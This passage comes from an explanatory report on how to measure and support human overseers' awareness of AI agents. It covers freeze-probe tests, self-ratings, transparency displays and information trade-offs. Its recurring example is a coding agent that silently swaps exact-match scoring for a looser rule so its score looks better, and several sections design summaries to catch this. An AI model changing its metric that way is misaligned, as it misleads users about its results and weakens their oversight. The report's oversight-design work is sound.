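SPAM caused more disruption, probably because it doesn't freeze the task, so people have to answer questions while they keep working. They can also put off a question until they are less busy, so SPAM may miss the moments when awareness is worst. Its scores also correlate with workload, so it is harder to tell whether a slow answer reflects poor awareness or a heavy workload.

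SAGAT did better still in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes, separate analysis by level or question, and enough participants. These studies detected the expected difference 94% of the time, which implies a rate of about 80% in the other 88. Some of those 88 combined all the answers into one score, but others asked questions only at the end or stopped the task just once or twice, so the figures don't show how much combining the answers lowered the rate.

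These percentages show how often a study found the difference that theory led researchers to expect, not how accurate SAGAT is. A good measure would find no difference where none existed. Studies that find nothing are also less likely to be published. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all of its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the method, though those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

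It is less clear which method better predicts people's performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* favours SAGAT, but Green and colleagues conclude from two meta-analyses, one of them Endsley's, that the methods predict it about equally well.

Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. This supports the method in general, but reliance on recall could still be a problem when testing overseers who read a report at their own pace. A pilot has to keep the altitude in mind, whereas a developer who can't recall which four files the agent changed can look them up. A test with the screen hidden would lower this developer's score for a harmless lapse.

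The strongest objection seems to be that the questions change what people notice. Someone who has just been asked what counts as a correct answer will probably check the scoring script before the next stop. The finding that freezes don't affect performance doesn't rule this out, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* calls for more research on it. In the meantime, an evaluator can stop some participants only once, at different points in the run, and check whether their answers match those of people who had already been stopped several times.

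For coding agents, freezing is usually the better choice. SAGAT normally needs a simulator because nobody can freeze a real aircraft, but an agent can often pause between two actions with little disruption. SPAM is better when the overseer would look up the fact in practice and only the speed of finding it matters.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they understood takes much less work. In the best-known questionnaire of this kind, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people finish a task and then rate their understanding, the demands on their attention, and the attention they had available. SART needs no task analysis and works for any job.

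People can't report that they are missing something they don't know about. A user who never saw the new scoring rule may rate her understanding of the score five out of five, because she has no reason to doubt it. A user who noticed the rule and is wondering what it will accept might rate his a three.

Self-ratings tend not to match test results. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some studies found a moderate correlation between SART ratings and scores on tests with factual questions, but most found no significant correlation. In one study, people with higher SART ratings were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Ratings also depend on how the task turned out, since people who succeed tend to think they knew what was going on.

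In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon et al. compared three methods on a military planning task: questions asked while the task was frozen, ratings given afterwards, and interviews about critical moments. Only scores from the freeze questions correlated significantly with performance. The three methods did not correlate significantly with each other, so they seem to have measured different things.

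Asking about each level separately doesn't fix the problem with ratings. Green and colleagues report that one such questionnaire, the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, did not predict overall performance in a meta-analysis. They advise against relying on ratings when awareness is critical to a system's purpose, as it is for any explanation meant to support oversight.

Trust and satisfaction are even less direct measures of awareness. A person can trust an agent because it explains itself pleasantly, or because nothing has gone wrong yet. In a second experiment by Paleja and colleagues, people rated the robot with decision trees as more intelligent than the one with no explanation, although the trees didn't help them build faster. Explanations likewise made the volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers much more confident but barely more accurate.

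Measuring decision quality isn't a reliable substitute for testing awareness either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

Ratings are still useful alongside factual questions. If participants rate how sure they are of each answer, the evaluator can identify confident errors. These are more dangerous than unsure ones, because someone who is unsure may check the work before accepting it. Satisfaction matters too, since people may stop reading an explanation they dislike, but it should not affect the awareness score.

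### Runs that last for hours

Few volunteers will sit through a nine-hour agent run, and a test that required it would be unrealistic, because most overseers do something else while the agent works. Green and colleagues faced a similar problem with military exercises, which are often long and hard to interrupt. They suggest a separate exercise that lasts less than a day, involves only some of the participants, and is controlled enough for the testers to know the true situation throughout.

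For an agent, the evaluator could replay a recorded run, cut to an hour or two by removing the waiting time. Most of the routine messages should stay in, because people will find the notice about the scoring rule too easily if it was one of 30 notices in the original run but is one of only three in the replay. A replay can't respond when someone intervenes, so testing whether people would stop the agent requires a live run, perhaps starting from a saved point shortly before the important decision.

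Participants should have other work to do and be free to check on the agent when they like. Some stops should come while they are busy with the other work, and some just after they have looked at the agent. If they do badly only when stopped during the other work, they probably need to check more often or get an alert. If they do badly even just after looking, the display is probably at fault.

If an evaluator picks every stop at random, all of them may come before an important event. For example, if the agent changes the scoring rule at action 140 of 200, five random stops have about a 17% chance (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of all coming before the change. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the run into five equal parts and choosing a random moment in each. The last stop then always comes after action 160, and participants still can't predict exactly when it will be.

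### Reviewing finished work

When the overseer only reviews the result, there is no ongoing situation to freeze. The evaluator can instead let people review the work as usual and decide whether to accept it, then close the summary and the trace and ask the questions before anyone reveals whether the decision was right. "What is the agent doing now?" becomes "What did the agent change?", and the projection questions are about how the finished work will behave.

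The evaluator can then reopen the material and ask again, timing the answers as SPAM does. Someone who couldn't say which files changed but finds the list in ten seconds has little to worry about. Someone who has the whole trace available and still thinks that all 11 points came from better answers has a comprehension problem that better access won't solve. The second round overstates perception, though, because people learn from the question what to look for. Only the first round can show whether they would have found the new scoring rule on their own.

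If the overseer will use the result later, some of the questions should come later too. People who have forgotten the new rule by then may need a reminder next to the score.

When evaluators can't interrupt real work or quiz people afterwards, Green and colleagues propose scoring the reports people already write for their jobs. Soldiers report on a list of things their commander needs to know, and testers who know the true situation can measure how many of these the soldiers reported, how accurately and how quickly. An overseer's handover note or code review comments could serve the same purpose. If the agent made five consequential changes and the note mentions three, one incorrectly, it covers 60% of the changes and is right about two of the three.

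Green and colleagues stress that their proposal still needs validation. An overseer may also leave out a change because it seemed too obvious to mention, so the evaluator should ask about omissions before counting them as failures of perception.

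## Dividing the overseer's attention among the three levels

An overseer's attention is limited, so information that improves one level of awareness can draw attention away from another. It can also help at a level it wasn't written for. Experiments have found both effects. Before adding to a summary, a designer needs some idea of which to expect.

### Better at predicting, worse at noticing

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example of a gain at one level causing a loss at another. In its four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The model multiplied either two or eight features, such as floor area, by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some people saw these amounts (the "clear" model) and others saw only the predicted price.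 Everyone saw the same apartments and almost identical predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing what it would predict, which is forward simulation, so the clear model helped with projection. But the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People with the clear model had the $350,000 figure on their screens, but they corrected the prediction *less* than people who couldn't see how the model worked. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

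The researchers had two possible explanations. People with the clear model had more numbers to read and may have overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Everyone also had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price, and people with the clear model may have kept their estimates too close to that guess. Their guesses were accurate and therefore high, while the others seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the extra bathrooms and guessed too low.

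The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing, and people with the clear model still corrected less, so the second explanation can't fully account for the result. Some participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and being able to see the model's workings no longer made a clear difference to how much they corrected it.

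In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and again the clear model did no detectable harm. This suggests that another remedy is to have people look at the case before they see the AI's account of it.

These were members of the public using one simple model, and a trained overseer might cope better with the extra numbers. Still, the same thing could happen to the user whose coding agent replaced exact match with semantic similarity. Suppose the agent's report explains in detail how the new rule calculates similarity. She learns to predict most of the rule's marks, but while reading about the calculation she doesn't notice that many answers in the next set are dates. The line "60 of these 300 answers are dates, which this rule often marks wrongly" would probably help her more than a better explanation of the calculation.

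### Explanations that slow people down

In the experiment described earlier, people watched a Minecraft robot and had nothing else to do. Paleja and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 30 people built the house together with the robot, so reading about the robot took time away from building. All of them had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each person first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

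Each person then built the house three more times, once with no explanation, once with short status phrases and once with decision trees. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the robots' programming was the same.

| | Status phrases | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | Faster than with no explanation | No faster than with no explanation, and slower than with status phrases |
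| **Experts** | Slower with explanations than without (both kinds combined) | |

Half of the participants saw only how the robot chose its actions, and the other half also saw its guess about what the participant was doing. Experts who saw both took longer, but the researchers found no such difference among novices.

Decision trees had been the best display for people who only watched. The second experiment didn't measure awareness, so it doesn't show whether the builders gained the same awareness from the trees. Perhaps the novices learned a lot from the trees but spent as much time reading them as they saved by using them. If so, the designer could show the trees before the work starts. Or perhaps the novices were too busy to read the trees properly and learned little, in which case a simpler display might be the only thing that helps.

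The result also applies more to teamwork than to oversight. The researchers had tuned the robot to be helpful, so experts could ignore its explanations at little risk. Explanations are most valuable to an overseer on the rare occasions when the AI does something wrong, and an experiment that measures only building time with a cooperative robot doesn't capture that benefit. The researchers also divided people into experts and novices after looking at their building times, which makes the difference between the groups less certain than if they had planned the division in advance.

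*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* supports the same conclusion. Heatmap explanations reduced workload, and less experienced users reported a greater impact and were more willing to adopt the system. Some experienced controllers preferred an AI that gave no explanation. They may have been wrong about what would help them, but an expert who already knows roughly what the system will do learns less from an explanation and still has to read it.

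### Adding information one level at a time

Much of the research on how the levels interact uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted from Endsley's levels. It sorts what an agent's display can show into three groups:

- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
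- **Level 2:** its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it expects, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

The boundaries differ slightly from those of Sanneman and Shah, who count a plan that a system is carrying out as level 3. Here the plan is level 1, and level 3 covers the results the agent expects from it. Comparisons between studies should therefore be based on what was on the screen, not on the level number.

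*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that tested the proposal made in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency*. In one programme, people watched a simulated landscape for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each person used four displays. The first showed the robot's location, resources, goal and view of its surroundings. The second added the main motive behind its actions, such as saving time. The third added predictions, such as when it would arrive and what resources it would use. The fourth added how uncertain the robot was about its information.

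The experimenters asked SAGAT-style questions at each level. People predicted the robot's future state better with the third display than with the first or second, as one would expect. They also understood its reasoning better with the third display than with the second, although the third added only predictions. This may be because consequences help to explain choices. Someone who can see that a shortcut would use up the robot's fuel needs less help to understand why it took the longer route. Perception and workload didn't differ between displays. The display accounted for only around 6% of the variation in the scores, and adding uncertainty brought no further gain.

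Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, looked at decisions instead of awareness. An agent recommended two plans for sending out unmanned vehicles, and the participant chose between them. In three of every eight missions the agent's advice was wrong because of information from outside, such as what the commander intended. The National Academies give the effect of each addition:

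| Added to the display | People correctly accepted the agent's advice | People correctly rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Up 11% | Up 12% |
| Predicted outcomes and uncertainty | Up 2% | Up 14% |

The second addition helped people reject bad advice, which is most of an overseer's job, but hardly changed how often they accepted good advice. It did not increase workload or response time. A later version of the experiment, also covered in the 2018 review, separated uncertainty from the other predictions. People again did best when they saw all the information, but this time they took longer to respond.

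Both results deserve some caution. The agent was wrong in 37.5% of missions, so people had good reason to read whatever might reveal a mistake. They might not keep reading if it were wrong in only one mission in a hundred. The designs were also cumulative, so everyone who saw predictions saw reasons too, and the experiments can't show whether the reasons were necessary once people had the predictions.

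In the third programme, one extra detail undid the benefit of an explanation. People guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason ("Dense Fog ahead"), and some saw the reason and the age of the report ("Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour"). When people knew little about the alternative route, the reason made them less likely to accept suggestions complacently and improved their choices, without increasing perceived workload. When they also saw the age of the report, their complacency and choices were about the same as with no reason. The likely cause is that "1 hour" is ambiguous, because the fog might have cleared or thickened since the report.

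In a second experiment, people had information about both routes, and reasons no longer helped. If anything, they made things worse for people who described themselves as prone to complacency. So the value of a reason depends on what the overseer can already see, and a designer who adds evidence to a display should check whether the existing explanations still help.

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations designed for different levels of awareness of a self-driving car. All of them produced higher SAGAT scores than no explanation, but unlike in some other experiments, the scores did not differ significantly between types of explanation. This may be because participants watched clips of 30 to 45 seconds online, with no other task competing for their attention. It may also be that any sensible explanation makes people watch more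 closely.

### Why workload rises in some studies and not in others

The National Academies cite a review in which Wickens and colleagues found significant support for the benefits of automation transparency across 15 studies. The Academies also note that the information on the displays varied widely, and that it isn't clear which kinds are most worth showing. The effect on workload is less settled. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites three studies in which transparency lowered workload, four in which it raised it and four in which it made little difference.

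One plausible explanation is that some information saves people work, while other information adds to it. Chen's group expected more information to mean more reading, but thought that a display could compensate by doing calculations for the operator. Our user could receive four scores (two programs under two rules) and do the subtraction herself, or she could receive a single sentence saying that only one or two of the 11 points came from better answers. The sentence contains less information but spares her the calculation. Combining formats is riskier. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review with 20 papers on explainability, mentions one study in which explanations raised cognitive load, particularly when several kinds were given at once, and another in which explanations slowed people down.

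Sanneman and colleagues express the trade-off mathematically. Their starting point is the *information bottleneck*, a method for shortening a description while keeping the part that matters for some purpose. Let X be the full details, Y the thing the person needs to know, and Z the shortened description. The method looks for the Z that maximizes

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

I(Y; Z) is how much Z reveals about what the person needs to know, and I(X; Z) is how much detail Z keeps, both measured in bits. The number β is the penalty for each bit of detail.

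Suppose the planetary rover can encounter eight equally common kinds of rock, of which four are worth 10 points and four are worth 3. The scientist wants to know what a rock is worth, which is one bit of information, because there are two equally likely answers. With β set at 0.2, three possible descriptions score as follows:

| Description | Detail retained | Information about value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
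| Name all eight kinds | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 |
| "Valuable" or "ordinary" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 |
| "Rock" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Two groups are best because they drop only details that don't affect the value. If one of the valuable rocks were worth 9 instead of 10, the grouping would introduce a small error, which might still be worth accepting.

In experiments with two simulated tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples, more detailed descriptions were associated with higher workload. Descriptions that conveyed the reward less accurately were associated with poorer understanding of which features mattered. They were also associated with poorer results on a second measure of understanding, based on how the agent should behave, but only in the grid task. The sample task needed more complicated pictures, and Sanneman and colleagues warn that a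 good grouping still has to be displayed well.

A designer won't usually calculate bits for a coding agent, but can use the same idea. A user deciding whether to accept the work needs to distinguish changes that affect how the score is calculated from changes that don't. She doesn't need to distinguish 200 actions, or even four edited files. If she instead has to judge whether the work can be undone, she needs to distinguish actions that version control can reverse from actions that it can't.

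### A calculation with three probabilities

Suppose that the user acts in time if she restores exact match before customers start using the program. To do so, she has to notice the new rule, understand that it makes the two scores impossible to compare, and predict that it will accept wrong answers. Suppose a test with many such users finds that 40% notice. Of those who notice, 80% understand, and of those who understand, 90% make the right prediction. The share who can act in time is

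0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288, or 29%

The designer can now compare possible improvements:

| Improvement | Calculation | Able to act in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 29% |
| Everyone who understands also predicts correctly | 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 | 32% |
| Everyone who notices also understands | 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 | 36% |
| 60% notice instead of 40% | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 43% |

A modest improvement in noticing raises the result more than perfect understanding would. Each extra percentage point of noticing adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 points to the result, whereas a point of understanding adds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a point of prediction adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If only 40% of users notice that the agent changed the rule, the result can't exceed 40%, however good the explanation of why it did so.

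The percentages for understanding and prediction apply only to people who succeeded at the level before, so the three percentages can be multiplied even if the levels aren't independent. But the result holds only if an improvement at one level leaves the other percentages unchanged, and this condition could fail in two ways.

People who notice only because of a prominent message may understand less than those who would have noticed anyway, who are probably more careful or more expert. If half of these newcomers understand, and 90% of those predict correctly, they add 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 points, for a total of 38%, which is still higher than the total from perfect understanding among the original 40%. The two options give the same total when 40% of the newcomers understand. Below that, the designer should work on understanding first.

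The message could also draw attention away from something else, as showing the apartment model's workings did. Suppose it raises noticing to 60% but pushes the agent's plan off the screen, and correct predictions fall from 90% to 60%. The result is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 29%, the same as the designer's starting figure.

### When the levels don't come in order

The calculation also assumes that people go through the levels in order and need all three. As mentioned earlier, Endsley replied to her critics that the levels are not a fixed sequence. The evidence supports her, at least about how people behave. Pilots' expectations guide where they look, and in the experiment with the robotic mule, predictions improved comprehension.

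But her answer makes the arithmetic less reliable, because a person who can start at any level doesn't have to pass through them in order. Suppose that before the run, our user reads, "This agent sometimes changes the metric when given a target score." This warning helps with projection, and according to the table, even perfect projection would raise the result only to 32%. But a warned user may well look for a changed metric. If the warning raises noticing from 40% to 65% and does nothing else, the result is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 47%, which is better than any of the improvements in the table.

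Some decisions don't need all three levels either, which is one way the Army model differs from Endsley's. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the agent's proposed action and its likely outcome. If 40% of users notice the new rule, and 90% of those can foresee that it will accept wrong dates, whether or not they know why the agent introduced it, then 36% can stop the program from going out. Better reasons wouldn't raise that figure. The suggestion is sensible, but the cumulative experiments above didn't test it, because participants never saw predictions without reasons.

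An overseer can be protected without knowing about the problem. A user who always scores the old and new programs with the same script will find that the gain is one or two points, even if she doesn't know the rule has changed.

If the decision needs all three levels, the multiplication describes well where people currently fail. But it doesn't reliably show what will fix the failure. Giving people a prediction may improve what they notice, for example, so the designer has to test each change.

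### A procedure for adding and removing information

An explanation's goal should name the decision the overseer faces. A goal such as "help the user decide whether to accept the new score" makes it possible to tell useful information from clutter, while "help the user oversee the agent" is too broad for that. If the overseer faces several decisions, each needs its own test of which information is useful.

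An evaluator can find the weakest level by choosing, for each level, the fact that would change the decision if the overseer had it wrong, and measuring how many overseers know it. General test scores can't be compared across levels because they depend on how hard the questions are. But when all the facts are necessary to the same decision, a low percentage at any level shows that the decision is going wrong there. Overseers should take the test while doing their usual other work, since the problem is how to divide their attention.

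A first attempt to repair a level should add the least information that could work, such as one line instead of a panel. Removing something, as with the age of RoboLeader's fog report, might also repair a level, as might moving it to a place where people see it only if they ask. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the internal workings of models.

All three levels need retesting after a repair, because the repair may have helped or harmed a level it wasn't meant to affect, and a different level may now be the weakest.

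Suppose a designer tests four versions of the coding agent's summary, each with 100 people. The results are invented:

| Version | Noticed the new rule | Of those, understood its effect on the score | Of those, predicted wrong answers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ordinary summary | 40% | 80% | 90% | 29% |
| B. A, with "The score no longer counts exact matches" at the top | 70% | 60% | 90% | 38% |
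| C. B, with "Under the new rule, the old program scores 70%" | 70% | 85% | 90% | 54% |
| D. C, with the agent's full reasoning and a list of changed lines | 55% | 85% | 90% | 42% |

Perception is the weakest level in version A, and adding one line fixes much of the problem. Many of the people who now notice the change don't see what it means, so comprehension becomes the weakest level in version B. The decision depends on how much the program improved, which the missing score would show more directly than an explanation of why the agent changed the rule. Version D contains everything in version C but does worse, because some readers give up before they reach the important line.

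With 100 people per version, the difference between B and C is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between C and D could be. The designer should still prefer C, because D is longer and has no demonstrated benefit over C. The full reasoning can go behind a link for the user deciding whether to let the agent edit scoring scripts again.

Skipping the retest because people like the longer version would be a mistake. The Minecraft builders also had a higher opinion of the robot with decision trees, even though the trees made neither group faster.

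### Which level to put first

If there is no time to test, the designer can make a reasonable guess from the overseer's situation.

Perception should usually come first when the overseer is busy with something else and the important events are rare. These conditions apply to most people who leave a coding agent running, and to everyone who runs several. The incident counts described earlier provide limited support for putting perception first.

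Comprehension should come first when the overseer will almost certainly notice the event but could easily misjudge it. If the agent stops and asks permission to replace the scoring rule, the user already knows about the change, so a larger heading won't help. She needs to know how the change will affect the comparison with last week. The explanation should also give more space to reasons when the evidence is unclear, as in the spacecraft study by Dutta and colleagues.

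Projection should come first when the overseer has little time or can't undo the action. At the reading speed given earlier, someone with 30 seconds to stop an agent can read about 150 tokens, roughly one paragraph, with no time left to think. "This will email 4,000 customers and can't be undone" helps that person more than an account of how the agent drew up the mailing list. Such moments may become more common. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents delegate to other agents, less time passes between a failure and its consequences, while supervisors have more to keep track of and a less accurate mental model of the system.

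Overseers can study some explanations before or after a task, however, rather than during it. The National Academies' committee expects that in fast-moving work, people will rely on live displays to make decisions, and explanations will mainly improve their mental models for next time. It also mentions a more pessimistic view, from a 2021 paper by Miller, that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI as it works and will have to learn about it in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards.

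For coding agents, the two views lead to much the same design. The screen where the user writes the request can include the warning that this agent changes metrics when it has a target, because at that point she has time to read it and can still remove the target. The notice that the rule has changed belongs beside the new score. The agent's reasons can wait until she reviews the work. Once a user has seen the warning twenty times, the designer can shorten it to a phrase, as long as a test shows that she still checks the metric.
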